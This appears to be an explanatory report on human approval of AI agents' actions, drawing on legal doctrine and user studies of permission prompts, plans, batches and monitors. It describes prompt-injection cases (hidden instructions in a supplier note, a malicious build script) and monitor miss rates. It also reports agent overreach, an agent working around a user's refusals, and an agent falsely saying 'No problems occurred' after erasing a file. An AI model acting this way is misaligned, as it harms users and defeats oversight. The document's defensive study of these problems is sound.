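Judges can disagree about how much warning is enough. Nelson and Bybee (2019) disagreed in *Henderson v. United Student Aid Funds, Inc* about a company that owned student loans and left their collection to a contractor, which hired debt collectors. Shyriaa Henderson said collectors had called her every 30 to 40 minutes on a number she had never given them in connection with her loans. The company's audits in 2000, 2009 and 2010 had noted improper collection practices. The company recommended corrective action but did not object when the contractor kept using the same collectors. Nelson held for the majority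 that a jury could find the company had ratified the collectors' conduct, through either actual knowledge or "willful ignorance", and Bybee dissented. The ruling, which the court later amended, allowed Henderson's claim to proceed without deciding that the company was liable.

In these cases the evidence concerned the warnings that had reached the principal, while in *Bock* it concerned the signer's own examination. Both kinds of evidence matter when a developer accepts changes that an AI agent has already made. If she accepts a long list of changed files without opening them, she knows that she doesn't know what changed, much like the buyer of the chandelier. If the agent's summary leaves out a deletion and nothing else on the screen indicates one, her position is closer to Click Media's. A manager who has learned from their own audit that staff accept such changes unread, and who does nothing,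 resembles the loan company.

The law does not readily treat approval of one thing as approval of another. DeMott describes *Siener v. Zeff*, in which a lawyer settled his client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and disappeared with the money. The client recovered the same sum from a fund that compensates victims of dishonest lawyers. The other driver's insurer then argued that the client had ratified the settlement by keeping the payment. The court would not rule for the insurer without looking further into the facts, because nothing in the papers the client had signed told him that taking the money would ratify the settlement.

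A principal who gives permission in advance can authorise an agent in general terms and need not consent to each deal, as DeMott explains. The agent has authority to act if it reasonably believes that the principal wants the act done. By analogy, the dispute over the developer's saved `git push` rule would be about whether anyone could reasonably have read it as permission to delete branches. Even in advance, the Restatement requires consent to a specific act or a specified type of act if the act would otherwise breach the agent's duty of loyalty, such as dealing with the principal on its own account.

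### Signatures that bind unread

In contract law, an adult who signs a document is generally bound by its terms, even if they can prove they didn't read them. Lawyers call this the duty to read, although signers aren't actually required to read anything. Courts make exceptions for fraud, hidden terms and some grossly unfair terms.

The principle can reach people who never saw the document. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court Appeals Cites Restatement Agency* (2018) describes *Dye v. Tamko Building Products*, a case about homeowners whose roofers had ordered, opened and installed packs of shingles. The manufacturer had printed its terms on the wrapping, including a clause that sent disputes to private arbitration instead of court. The appeals court held the homeowners to that clause because hiring the roofers to buy and install the shingles also authorised them to accept the terms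 of sale. The court based its decision on the visible wording and the roofers' job, regardless of whether any roofer had read the wrapping.

Agency law protects outsiders in a similar way. If a principal's words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that an agent has authority, the agent's act can bind the principal regardless of what the two privately agreed. DeMott notes that a parallel rule applies to approvals, so a principal who appears to have ratified an act may be unable to deny the ratification once the other side has relied on that appearance to its detriment.

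American courts presume that government officials have properly done their duty unless someone produces clear evidence that they have not. The best-known cases associated with this rule, called the presumption of regularity, are the *Morgan* cases, a series of Supreme Court decisions about the fees that market agencies could charge for selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The Secretary of Agriculture had set maximum rates, and the agencies claimed that he had not properly considered the evidence. In 1936 the Court agreed that the person who decides must consider the evidence, although assistants may sift and summarise it first.

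By 1941 the agencies had questioned the Secretary in court about how closely he had studied the record and how much he had left to his staff. The Court ruled that this questioning should not have been allowed, because judges do not have to explain under oath how they reached their decisions and the Secretary was entitled to the same protection. Officials still had to consider the evidence, but challengers lost the most direct way to prove that an official had not done so. In 1971 the Court allowed such questioning after a strong showing of bad faith, or where officials had made no formal findings and a court had no other way to review the decision.

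### Why the answers differ

Whether the law treats a signature as review depends largely on whom the signature protects. Each party to a contract needs to rely on the other's signature, and the signer could have read the document. If an unread signature did not count, anyone could escape a bad bargain by claiming not to have read it. But if ratification did not require knowledge, the approver would be bound by acts he had neither authorised nor understood. In debt collection, a lawyer's signature influences someone who cannot check whether the lawyer reviewed the complaint. Bock could not see Gulko's screen, and a lawyer's name on the complaint gave Bock a reason to take the claim more seriously.

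It also matters whether the law requires only a decision or a decision made in a certain way. A contract needs only outward agreement, which a signature shows. A lawyer's certificate and an affidavit each require a particular kind of examination, so the requirement would have no effect if judges ignored how the signer worked. The *Morgan* cases don't fit neatly into either category. Officials must consider the evidence, but courts usually judge them by their written reasons and the record, partly to avoid examining the official's thinking in every disputed case. This compromise is harder to defend when a company's approval record contains neither reasons nor the material the approver saw.

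Suppose one of the forty customer replies the supervisor approved promised a refund that the company did not owe. The company could only weakly defend itself against the customer by saying that nobody had read the reply, since the customer had good reason to take it as the company's word. But if a regulator asked whether a person had reviewed the reply, the supervisor's approval click would prove very little.

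### Human involvement in automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for some contracts, for decisions that other laws authorise and for explicit consent. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, an organisation can't avoid the article by adding a person who routinely applies the computer's result. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

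The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to Uber in 2023. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts over suspected fraud and argued that members of its risk team had reviewed the cases. The court found that their role was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what knowledge or qualifications they had. An approval record with two reviewers' names would not have shown this either.

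Later that year, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when it grants or refuses a loan. A bank employee's signature on the refusal therefore does not necessarily take the score outside Article 22.

The United Kingdom has replaced its version of the article. A decision is now solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. In judging this, an organisation must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated assessment of a person's characteristics. The ICO's test of real influence remains a useful guide, but the consequences of a rubber-stamp review have changed. UK law permits most automated decisions if the organisation tells people about them and lets them contest the result and obtain human intervention,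 with tighter limits where the decision uses sensitive data. A company that wrongly counts rubber stamps as human decisions may therefore fail to provide safeguards the law requires.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. An ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside this category. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

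Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each output. It comes closest for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, where two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. In 2026 the EU delayed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

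| Doctrine | What the signature or approval must show | What evidence counts | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful attorney involvement | the lawyer's own judgement about this debtor | time records, documents consulted, the lawyer's testimony | the debtor who sues |
| Affidavits | personal knowledge of the facts sworn to | the signer's testimony, the records consulted | the party relying on the affidavit |
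| Ratification | knowledge of the material facts, or a choice to go ahead without it | warnings, audits, what the principal received | the party claiming ratification |
| Duty to read | outward agreement | the signature, how visible the terms were | the signer who wants to escape |
| Presumption of regularity | an official decision | written findings and the record, rarely the official's testimony | the challenger |
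| GDPR, Article 22 | real human influence on the decision | the reviewer's authority, competence and information | in practice, the organisation |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | no signature in most cases; people must be able to oversee the system | design, instructions, testing | the provider, for the design |

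## Choosing between single, plan, batch and blanket approval

Anyone setting up approvals for an AI agent has to choose how much a single "yes" covers, and that choice limits what the approval can later prove. A broad approval can include items that nobody examined, while a developer who answers two hundred prompts in a day probably won't think about the last fifty.

### One action at a time

A per-action prompt appears just before the action, so it can show details that were not known earlier, such as the exact address an email will go to. The approver can stop that email without delaying anything else, but she sees little of what came before it. For example, an agent might copy a customer list to a temporary folder, compress it as `report.zip`, and ask to upload the file to a sharing site. Each prompt looks ordinary on its own, which is why *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden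 Workflow* (2026) tested approval screens that link an action to earlier steps.

The other drawback is time. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people use commercial agents for tasks such as planning a trip. Seven disliked checking the work only at the end, but one said they would rather do the job themselves than check every step. When a result was wrong, participants usually went back through the agent's steps from the beginning, corrected the mistake and had the agent redo the work after it.

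The researchers used this pattern to build a model for choosing when the agent should stop for a check. The model balances the time each check takes against the work the agent would have to repeat if an error went unnoticed. In a second study, 48 people tried both these intermediate checks and a single check at the end. The intermediate checks cut the time to finish a task by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them.

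The comparison didn't include a prompt at every step, so it doesn't measure how much time fewer prompts would save. In the model, the agent can also fix an error by redoing the work, which is possible for a badly filled spreadsheet but not for an email sent to the wrong customer. The prompt has to come before any action that nobody can undo or that affects other people, even if a later check would save time. Per-action approval suits these actions best, if there are few enough for someone to read each one.

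### A plan before the work starts

A plan lets the approver judge whether the agent has understood the goal and chosen a sensible way to reach it. It interrupts the approver only once, when changing course is easiest. But the approver can only judge what the plan describes, and the details that cause harm often don't exist when the plan is written.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment with 248 people and six simulated everyday tasks, including payments and travel bookings. Depending on their group, participants could edit the agent's plan, step in while the agent carried it out, do both, or do neither. Every plan for the three riskier tasks had a fault, but most participants trusted the plans anyway. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well trust matched plan quality, the groups scored between 0.03 and 0.27 on those tasks and at least 0.75 on the three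 tasks with good plans.

Editing helped with one of the faulty plans, which had combined two actions into one step, causing the agent to miss a transaction. But editing tended to make the good plans worse. On one task, the agent succeeded 95% of the time when it planned and acted alone, but only 75% of the time when participants could edit the plan first.

Another task had a correct plan, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. It got the task right at most 6% of the time when nobody could step in, and about 22% of the time when participants could. Reviewing the plan more carefully would not have prevented that error. The agent ran on a much older model, so its error rates are weak evidence about current products, but a newer agent can still choose the wrong flight while following a correct plan.

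Agents may also depart from the plan. According to *From Plan to Action* (2026), coding agents told to follow a standard series of phases sometimes skipped phases, reordered them or added steps, depending on the model. Those plans came from the software's built-in instructions, so agents may follow users' own plans more or less closely. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) describes a safeguard in which each task has a declared list of the files to be changed, and a change to any other file stops the work.

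With this safeguard, approving a plan limits the agent to what the plan describes. If a developer approves a plan that names two files, the software stops the agent when it tries to use a third. Plan approval suits work made up of many small, reversible steps, especially if someone will check the result before it takes effect.

### Many items in one decision

A batch lets the approver notice problems that would be hard to see in separate prompts. A supervisor with forty replies on one screen can notice that the agent has written to the same customer twice, or that every reply quotes last month's delivery charge. She can also release all forty without reading any of them. Whether the approval is honest depends on how the organisation assembles the batch and what it later claims about the review.

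The items should be alike in kind and consequence. Thirty refunds with identical wording aren't alike if one is for £4 and another for £4,000. A person or program other than the agent should separate out the exceptions, because a summary that is true of most items can mislead the approver about the rest. The judge's remark about fines misled Aguilar-Vera's group in this way. The approver should then open a sample that she or the software picks at random. The record should describe her decision as approval of a rule or a sample, not of each item.

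Suppose that on Monday morning the agent has prepared forty actions for the supervisor, all listed as "Reply to customer". Thirty-seven send the same delivery update and differ only in the name, order number and new date. The other three replies would:

- promise a refund of £180,
- confirm a new delivery address,
- answer a customer who says that a heater burned her hand.

The software compares each reply with the standard text and sets aside any that depart from it, promise money or change a customer's details. The supervisor decides on those three one by one. She approves the refund after checking the order, and holds the address change until she has confirmed that the account holder requested it. She rejects the reply about the burn and passes the complaint to the company's lawyers.

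For the remaining thirty-seven, she reads the standard text once and opens eight replies at random. If one of the thirty-seven is faulty, she has an 8/37 chance of opening it, or about 22%. Her chance of opening at least one faulty reply rises to about 73% if five are faulty and about 94% if ten are. These figures assume she would recognise the fault.

Eight good replies are therefore strong evidence against a fault that affects most of the batch, such as an error in the standard text, but weak evidence against a single misaddressed message. She would have to open thirty-four of the thirty-seven to have a 90% chance of finding one bad reply. It makes more sense for software to check the name, order number and date in every reply against the order database, and for her to use the sample to look for problems the software wasn't programmed to catch. If she finds one, she should hold the whole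 batch until she knows how many replies it affects. If a single mistake could seriously hurt someone, as with medical results, a person should read every message.

The supervisor has made four decisions instead of forty. A fair description of the fourth is "Approved the standard delivery update for 37 orders after opening eight; software checked names, order numbers and dates in all 37."

### Permission for actions not yet known

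With a blanket approval, the approver can judge only the rule, because she can't know which actions will follow. She approves the rule once, perhaps at a calm moment, and the agent doesn't interrupt her for anything the rule covers. She should therefore ask whether she could accept the worst action the rule allows, not only the one she has in mind.

Many practitioners already seem to think this way. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use agents in software work and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, and 81.3% were more willing to grant access when it had clear limits.

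An approval's bounds include how long it lasts and where it applies. The developer's `npm test *` rule stays in force after the session ends but applies only in one repository. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, which covers its code editor, warns that global auto-approval removes confirmation prompts in every workspace and recommends a session-only setting where that is enough. GitHub cautions that an option such as `--allow-all-tools` gives Copilot the same access to files as the user and lets it run any command the user could. If a developer who can delete the company's live database uses such an option, the agent can delete it too.

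### How far an approval reaches

A user who asks an agent to "clean up old branches" hasn't said which copies to remove, how old is old, whether colleagues' branches count, or whether cleaning up means deleting. If the agent deletes a branch only from the user's machine, the user can usually fetch it back from the server, but if it deletes the server's copy, colleagues may lose work. When a request has two reasonable readings and one could do much more damage, the approval doesn't clearly cover the more damaging one. The agent can resolve this by asking one question that lists the branches and their locations.

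Anthropic instructs Claude Code's automated reviewer to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and to treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction. This can irritate a user who did mean the server. But an unnecessary question takes a few seconds to answer, while restoring a colleague's branch may take an afternoon or be impossible.

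Allowing an agent to act somewhere is also different from asking it to do everything it can there. Salerno and colleagues interviewed someone who gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent also changed other projects, which its permissions allowed but the request didn't cover.

An earlier approval covers a later action only if the reasons for it still apply. Discussing its reviewer's mistakes, Anthropic writes that "one approval isn't a pattern." For example, a developer may approve deleting one branch because she knows its changes are already in the main code. The agent can't infer from this that the next branch is safe to delete, even though the command looks almost the same.

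If software turns several approvals into a standing rule, the rule may not reflect what the person wants, because they could have been approving out of tiredness. One interviewee told Salerno and colleagues that after a run of similar requests, "I stopped caring". About a third of the survey respondents said they had become less careful over time.

Refusals also vary in scope. Another interviewee refused several requests from Codex while debugging, and the agent then stopped asking and continued in another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach went against the refusals. Users often want the agent to find another way, but someone who refuses to let it read a password file may mean that it should not use the password at all. A prompt could let people refuse either one command or the whole approach.

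### What Anthropic's usage figures can show

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August, it reported the 97% figure mentioned earlier and said that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. These figures suggest, but don't quite prove, that people read plans and approve prompts without reading them.

Careful reviewers would have a high approval rate if nearly all requests were safe. Suppose two developers each answer 1,000 prompts, 20 of them dangerous. One refuses the 20 dangerous commands and 10 others she would rather handle differently. The other approves all the dangerous commands and refuses 30 harmless ones because he doesn't recognise them. Both have an approval rate of 97%, so an auditor can only tell them apart by knowing which requests they refused. In Anthropic's experiment, most testers approved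 a planted dangerous command, which is better evidence of inattention than the approval rate.

The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Anthropic doesn't explain how it sampled the prompts or whether it counted them the same way both times. In those months, users may have added rules that removed some prompts or moved to auto mode, and the agent may have improved.

The 39% is more informative about attention, because people pressing "Yes" out of habit wouldn't reject that many plans, so at least some of them read enough to object. But a plan offers more to disagree with than `npm test` does, and rejecting it may just be a request for changes. A developer might reject a plan because she prefers a different library and still overlook a risky step in the next version. The figure supports putting important choices into plans, where people seem willing to object, but it doesn't support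 treating an accepted plan as a safety review.

As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule letting some shell commands (typed commands such as `npm test`) run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command for an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter rule is almost as broad as a rule allowing every shell command, since a Python script can delete files or send data elsewhere. If both percentages refer to all active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who created a rule created one with very few limits.

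A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed altogether. The users may have been careless or working in an isolated environment where the agent could do little harm, but Anthropic doesn't separate the two. Either way, the fact that a person started the session doesn't show that anyone approved a particular command in it.

Anthropic published the August figures to support making automated review the default, and outsiders can't check them. The survey by Salerno and colleagues relies instead on self-reports, which probably overstate how carefully people read. Even so, only 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default.

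### When people write their own rules

A blanket rule seems to have one clear advantage over a prompt, because the user can decide what to forbid before the agent suggests something appealing. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether such rules protect people better. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an assistant through 18 actions in one simulated day, which involved an inbox, a calendar and a trip to the airport.

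The day's tasks required eleven of the actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach. The assistant proposed to:

- call the airport to confirm the flight,
- add $12 travel insurance,
- buy a $25 lounge pass,
- permanently delete an old work timesheet,
- post publicly that the user was travelling,
- read the user's bank transactions,
- read the user's private messages.

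One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model had reviewed the actions in advance, letting eight run and sending the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participants. The third group first wrote four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five required actions, such as looking up the travel time, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

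| | Approve each action | Model reviews first | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent deciding, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach prompts approved | 96 of 238 | 142 of 308 | 133 of 199 |

After adjustment for the order of the actions and differences between them, the group with its own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with model review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts, but the saving in total time was too small and uncertain to count as a real difference.

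Most of the rules left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, a person had approved 133 when prompted, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

People understandably chose "ask", since they didn't know what the assistant would propose, and a flat "never" on spending would have blocked the airport ride along with the lounge pass. The broad categories don't fully explain the choice, though, because 23 of the 35 participants also chose "ask" for private data, where every action that day turned out to be overreach. It is harder to explain why they then approved 67% of the overreach they saw, when people with no rules approved 40%.

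Loose rules don't explain the gap, because 133 of the group's 245 overreach actions (54%) would still have run if the 15 automatic actions had all been blocked. Uneven recruitment doesn't explain it either. Yan assigned the first participants at random but later recruited extra people only for the group with rules. The gap was larger, 25.0 points, among the 94 eligible participants from the random phase, although only 16 of them had written rules.

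Selection explains part of the difference in approval rates. Participants who were firmly against something could choose "never" and avoid prompts they would have refused, so the remaining decisions were more lenient. But even counting the 31 actions that "never" rules blocked, 60% of the overreach in their group still ran, compared with 40% in the group that approved each action.

Fatigue from too many prompts is also unlikely, because the group with rules saw fewer prompts than the group without. The people with rules don't seem to have hurried more, either. Yan's totals work out to about nine seconds per prompt with rules and eight without, although the group without rules also had to answer trivial prompts.

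Participants' preferences don't seem to fully explain why the group with rules approved more overreach. All participants had answered eight questions beforehand about what an assistant should do automatically, ask about or never do. After Yan accounted for those answers, the group with rules still approved 19.5 percentage points more of the overreach it saw than the group with model review. Participants with rules also received 56 prompts for actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24 of them.

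One remaining possibility is that choosing "ask" felt like a precaution in itself. The assistant was following the participant's instructions when it showed the prompt, which may have made the proposal seem more acceptable. The study didn't test this, and Yan says it can't identify the cause. It also can't show that writing rules makes people worse at reviewing, because the three designs differed in several ways at once.

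The 133 approvals weren't all rubber stamps, either. "Overreach" in the study meant an action outside the assigned task, and some participants may have sincerely wanted the insurance. Even in the group that approved each action, 88% let the assistant call the airport. The money and messages weren't real, so approving had no real consequences. But participants felt equally in control under all three designs, so an organisation can't rely on users' feelings about its approvals to judge whether they protect people.

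An "ask" rule doesn't forbid anything, so a record from the group with rules would look more reassuring than it should. It would show a policy the user had written and, for most of the overreaching actions that ran, the user's own "yes". Anyone relying on such a policy should count its "allow" and "never" rules and treat the rest as decisions that someone still has to make. Yan suggests narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one familiar recipient but still prompting for new ones. These might make people more willing to commit in advance, but the study didn't test them.

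### Combining the units

Most tasks need more than one kind of approval. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system in which agents help scientists run computing workflows. By default, an agent can read logs and edit files inside the user's project without asking. It needs confirmation for other changes and for every workflow it submits. Whether the agent must ask depends on where it acts and what the consequences are, so scientists can control what runs without approving every corrected typo.

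The same approach would suit the developer with the delivery-date bug. She can give blanket permission to read the project and to run its tests in an isolated environment, because she can accept the worst that either could do. She approves a plan that names the two files to change, and the software stops the agent if it tries to edit a third. She then reads the finished change and answers a separate prompt before the agent pushes it to the shared repository. Compared with Manual mode, she makes one decision about the plan instead of answering prompts for the edit and the tests, and the remaining prompt is for the step that affects her colleagues.

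A user's blanket approval should not cover the files that hold the agent's own permissions. An agent that could edit those files without asking could also change which actions need approval, which is partly why PegasusAI Studio requires a prompt for edits outside the project.

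## What the approver must be shown in order to understand

The prompt before a push protects the developer's colleagues only if she can tell from it what the push will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reports that 15 of 21 agent products asked people to approve individual operations as of April 2026. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared five commercial agents with 21 proposed permission systems and found sizeable gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

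A person can read an approval prompt carefully and still approve an action without understanding it. The prompt may show a command but not its effect, or the danger may come from something the agent did earlier.

### Commands that hide their effects

Suppose an agent asks to run `cargo build`, which turns Rust source code into a program. During the build, a malicious script in one of the project's outside packages reads the user's SSH key, a file that can give access to other machines, and changes the user's command-line settings. The approval prompt shows only `cargo build`, which looks routine.

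*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain why reading a command carefully may not help. A longer command can be just as hard to judge. In another example, a user asked Codex to replace one word in one file. The approval prompt displayed a one-line script that checked whether the file existed, edited it and searched it afterwards. A description of the effect, "hello" becoming "replaced", would have been shorter than the script and much easier to check.

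The researchers analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub issues, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a database of security flaws. Of the 290 reports, 158 involved confirmed harm to someone, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing its impact.

User review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. At least six cases fell into both groups.

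These counts can't measure how often prompts mislead people, because someone who approves an obscure command and comes to no harm has little reason to post about it. The labels also depend on judgement. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its work. They conclude that excessive, uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything. That is plausible, but some of the 80 may just have wanted the agent to work faster.

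People also tend to save their attention for requests that look dangerous. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. A build command in a programming task doesn't look like a high-risk request or an unexpected one. Some respondents said they focus on the file named in the request (31.8%) or on the command or title (25.2%), but none of these details would reveal the malicious script.

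Extra checking doesn't help if it can't expose the fault. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw agents' work, running tests and inspecting outputs. They never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. Similarly, the developer with the delivery-date bug could review the fix, see every test pass, and still not learn that it fails in leap years if no test covered one.

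### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

Suppose a user has an agent check suppliers' invoices against the accounts and report the results to an outside auditor, who should receive "summary totals only". The agent reads a supplier's note that contains an attacker's hidden instructions, follows them, and copies raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. It then asks for approval to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

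The user permits the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file's name is not suspicious. To recognise the violation, the approver must connect the attachment to the earlier copying and to the user's restriction.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* uses this example to introduce the Cumulative Consent Ledger, an approval screen that makes those connections for the approver. To test it, the researchers assigned 80 people to four displays, 20 to each. Everyone made 12 decisions, giving 960 in total, and half of the requests violated the user's restrictions. The displays were:

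- a conventional prompt with a short description of the action,
- a prompt that added the exact details of the action, such as the file and recipient,
- a full log that also showed the user's original instructions and every earlier event in time order,
- the ledger, which contained the same facts as the log but linked the relevant events and stated their combined effect.

In the invoice case, the ledger shows the approver that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows" and that sending it would transfer it to the auditor. It doesn't label the action a violation, so the approver still has to compare the effect with the restriction.

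| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Benign requests approved | Comprehension | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Linked summary (the ledger) | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

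Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the conventional prompt and the full log, and by another 8.3 points with the linked summary. Adjusting for differences such as task type and workflow length reduced the second drop to 7.9 points. Its 95% credible interval ran from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more, so the summary may have made no difference. There is slightly stronger evidence that the summary saved time, about 5 seconds per decision, with an interval from 0.1 to 11 seconds.

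The researchers hadn't preregistered the analysis by publicly fixing their method beforehand, and they call the results exploratory. The participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. They also saw dangerous requests far more often than most approvers do at work, where long runs of harmless prompts would probably make people less alert.

The small fall in approvals of safe requests matters more when unsafe requests are rare. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 requests are unsafe and people decide at the same rates as in the study. With the conventional prompt, they would approve five or six unsafe requests and refuse about 83 safe ones. With the linked summary, they would approve two or three unsafe requests and refuse about 140 safe ones. The extra refusals are worthwhile if an unsafe request could expose customer data and a mistaken refusal wastes a minute, but not if the worst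 outcome is a badly formatted file.

The linked summary didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several earlier steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 of these unsafe requests with the summary and 7 of 30 with the log. The groups are small, but the researchers suggest that one sentence may compress such a chain too much, and that a diagram or a step-by-step account might work better.

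### Where the summary gets its facts

The ledger relies on a monitor that records what the agent does and never uses the agent's own description. For each file, the monitor keeps a set of sources, written L. If the agent makes a new file z′ from files z₁ to zₖ, the new file inherits at least all of their sources:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

Copying or compressing a file therefore doesn't erase its history. If the agent packs `report.csv` into `report.zip`, the monitor still connects the new file to the raw invoices.

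The rule cautiously keeps every source, even if little of its content ended up in the new file. A file that contains only totals also comes from raw invoice rows, so the sentence about the attachment could describe either a permitted file or a forbidden one. The approver has to be able to open the evidence and see whether the agent copied the rows or added them up.

Participants in the study judged summaries that were correct, but a real monitor sometimes misses violations. In a separate test with 120 scripted violations, the monitor flagged 107, missed 7 and reported that there was too little evidence to judge the other 6. It also raised 5 false alarms on 120 harmless cases. It detected 86% of violations that depended on earlier events, but 64% when it received only part of the activity record.

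The researchers also let the monitor block actions without asking anyone. Without blocking, two agents running on small models carried out unsafe actions in 52 and 58 of 120 malicious runs. With blocking, they did so in 6 and 7, and each completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. Blocking is a separate safeguard from better displays, but if the monitor misses a violation, it neither blocks the action nor warns the approver.

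### Clearer displays and false confidence

An approver can find a screen easier to use without becoming much better at spotting mistakes. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues studied this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), using Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm.

In the first, people used the agent's existing display, which lists its steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to calculate what a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six attempts the agent hadn't found the youth price and had estimated it, but only three participants noticed. On another task, one participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the browser showed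 two.

For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter displays and asked people to judge finished answers. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a checklist of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, so these figures are only a rough guide to which display works better. The participants' explanations are more useful. Several who accepted a wrong answer wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow a reasonable process and still carry out a step badly.

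The third study compared the original display with a new one that combined the checklist, highlighted evidence and links to the agent's steps.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when people correctly rejected a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people accepted a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |

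The difference in accuracy amounts to two judgements out of 48. People found errors faster on average, although the confidence interval includes zero. The interval for the rise in false confidence only just excludes zero. With so few participants, the effect sizes are unreliable, but the study gives no good reason to assume that faster reviews are more accurate. Participants were also checking completed answers rather than deciding whether to allow an action.

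The researchers suggest that green check marks may have contributed to the false confidence. They had prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement got a check mark whenever the agent claimed to have met it, even if it hadn't. In the ledger study, by contrast, people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the linked summary than with the log. The ledger's facts came from an independent record, and it included no verdict. The two studies differ in too many ways to prove that this explains the different results, but a designer has little to gain from displaying an agent's claim as a confirmed fact.

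### What a prompt must contain

The ledger's design principles and the interviews and survey by Salerno and colleagues support six rules for any action serious enough to need a person's decision.

1. Repeat the user's restriction in the user's own words. An approver who sees "summary totals only" beside the request doesn't have to remember it or trust the agent's paraphrase.
2. Show the exact action, including the tool, the files and the recipient. These details should come from the software that will carry out the action. In one incident that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent reported "No problems occurred" just after it had erased a file.
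3. State the combined effect of this action and the earlier ones that matter, in a sentence that someone can compare with the restriction.
4. Link each claim to its evidence, and say so plainly when evidence is missing. An unknown effect should not look like a safe one.
5. Show whether anyone can undo the action, and how. In the filesystem reports where the outcome was known, 40% of the cases involved damage that users couldn't fully recover from.
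6. Ask again if the action changes after approval. An approved action can differ from the one that the software finally executes.

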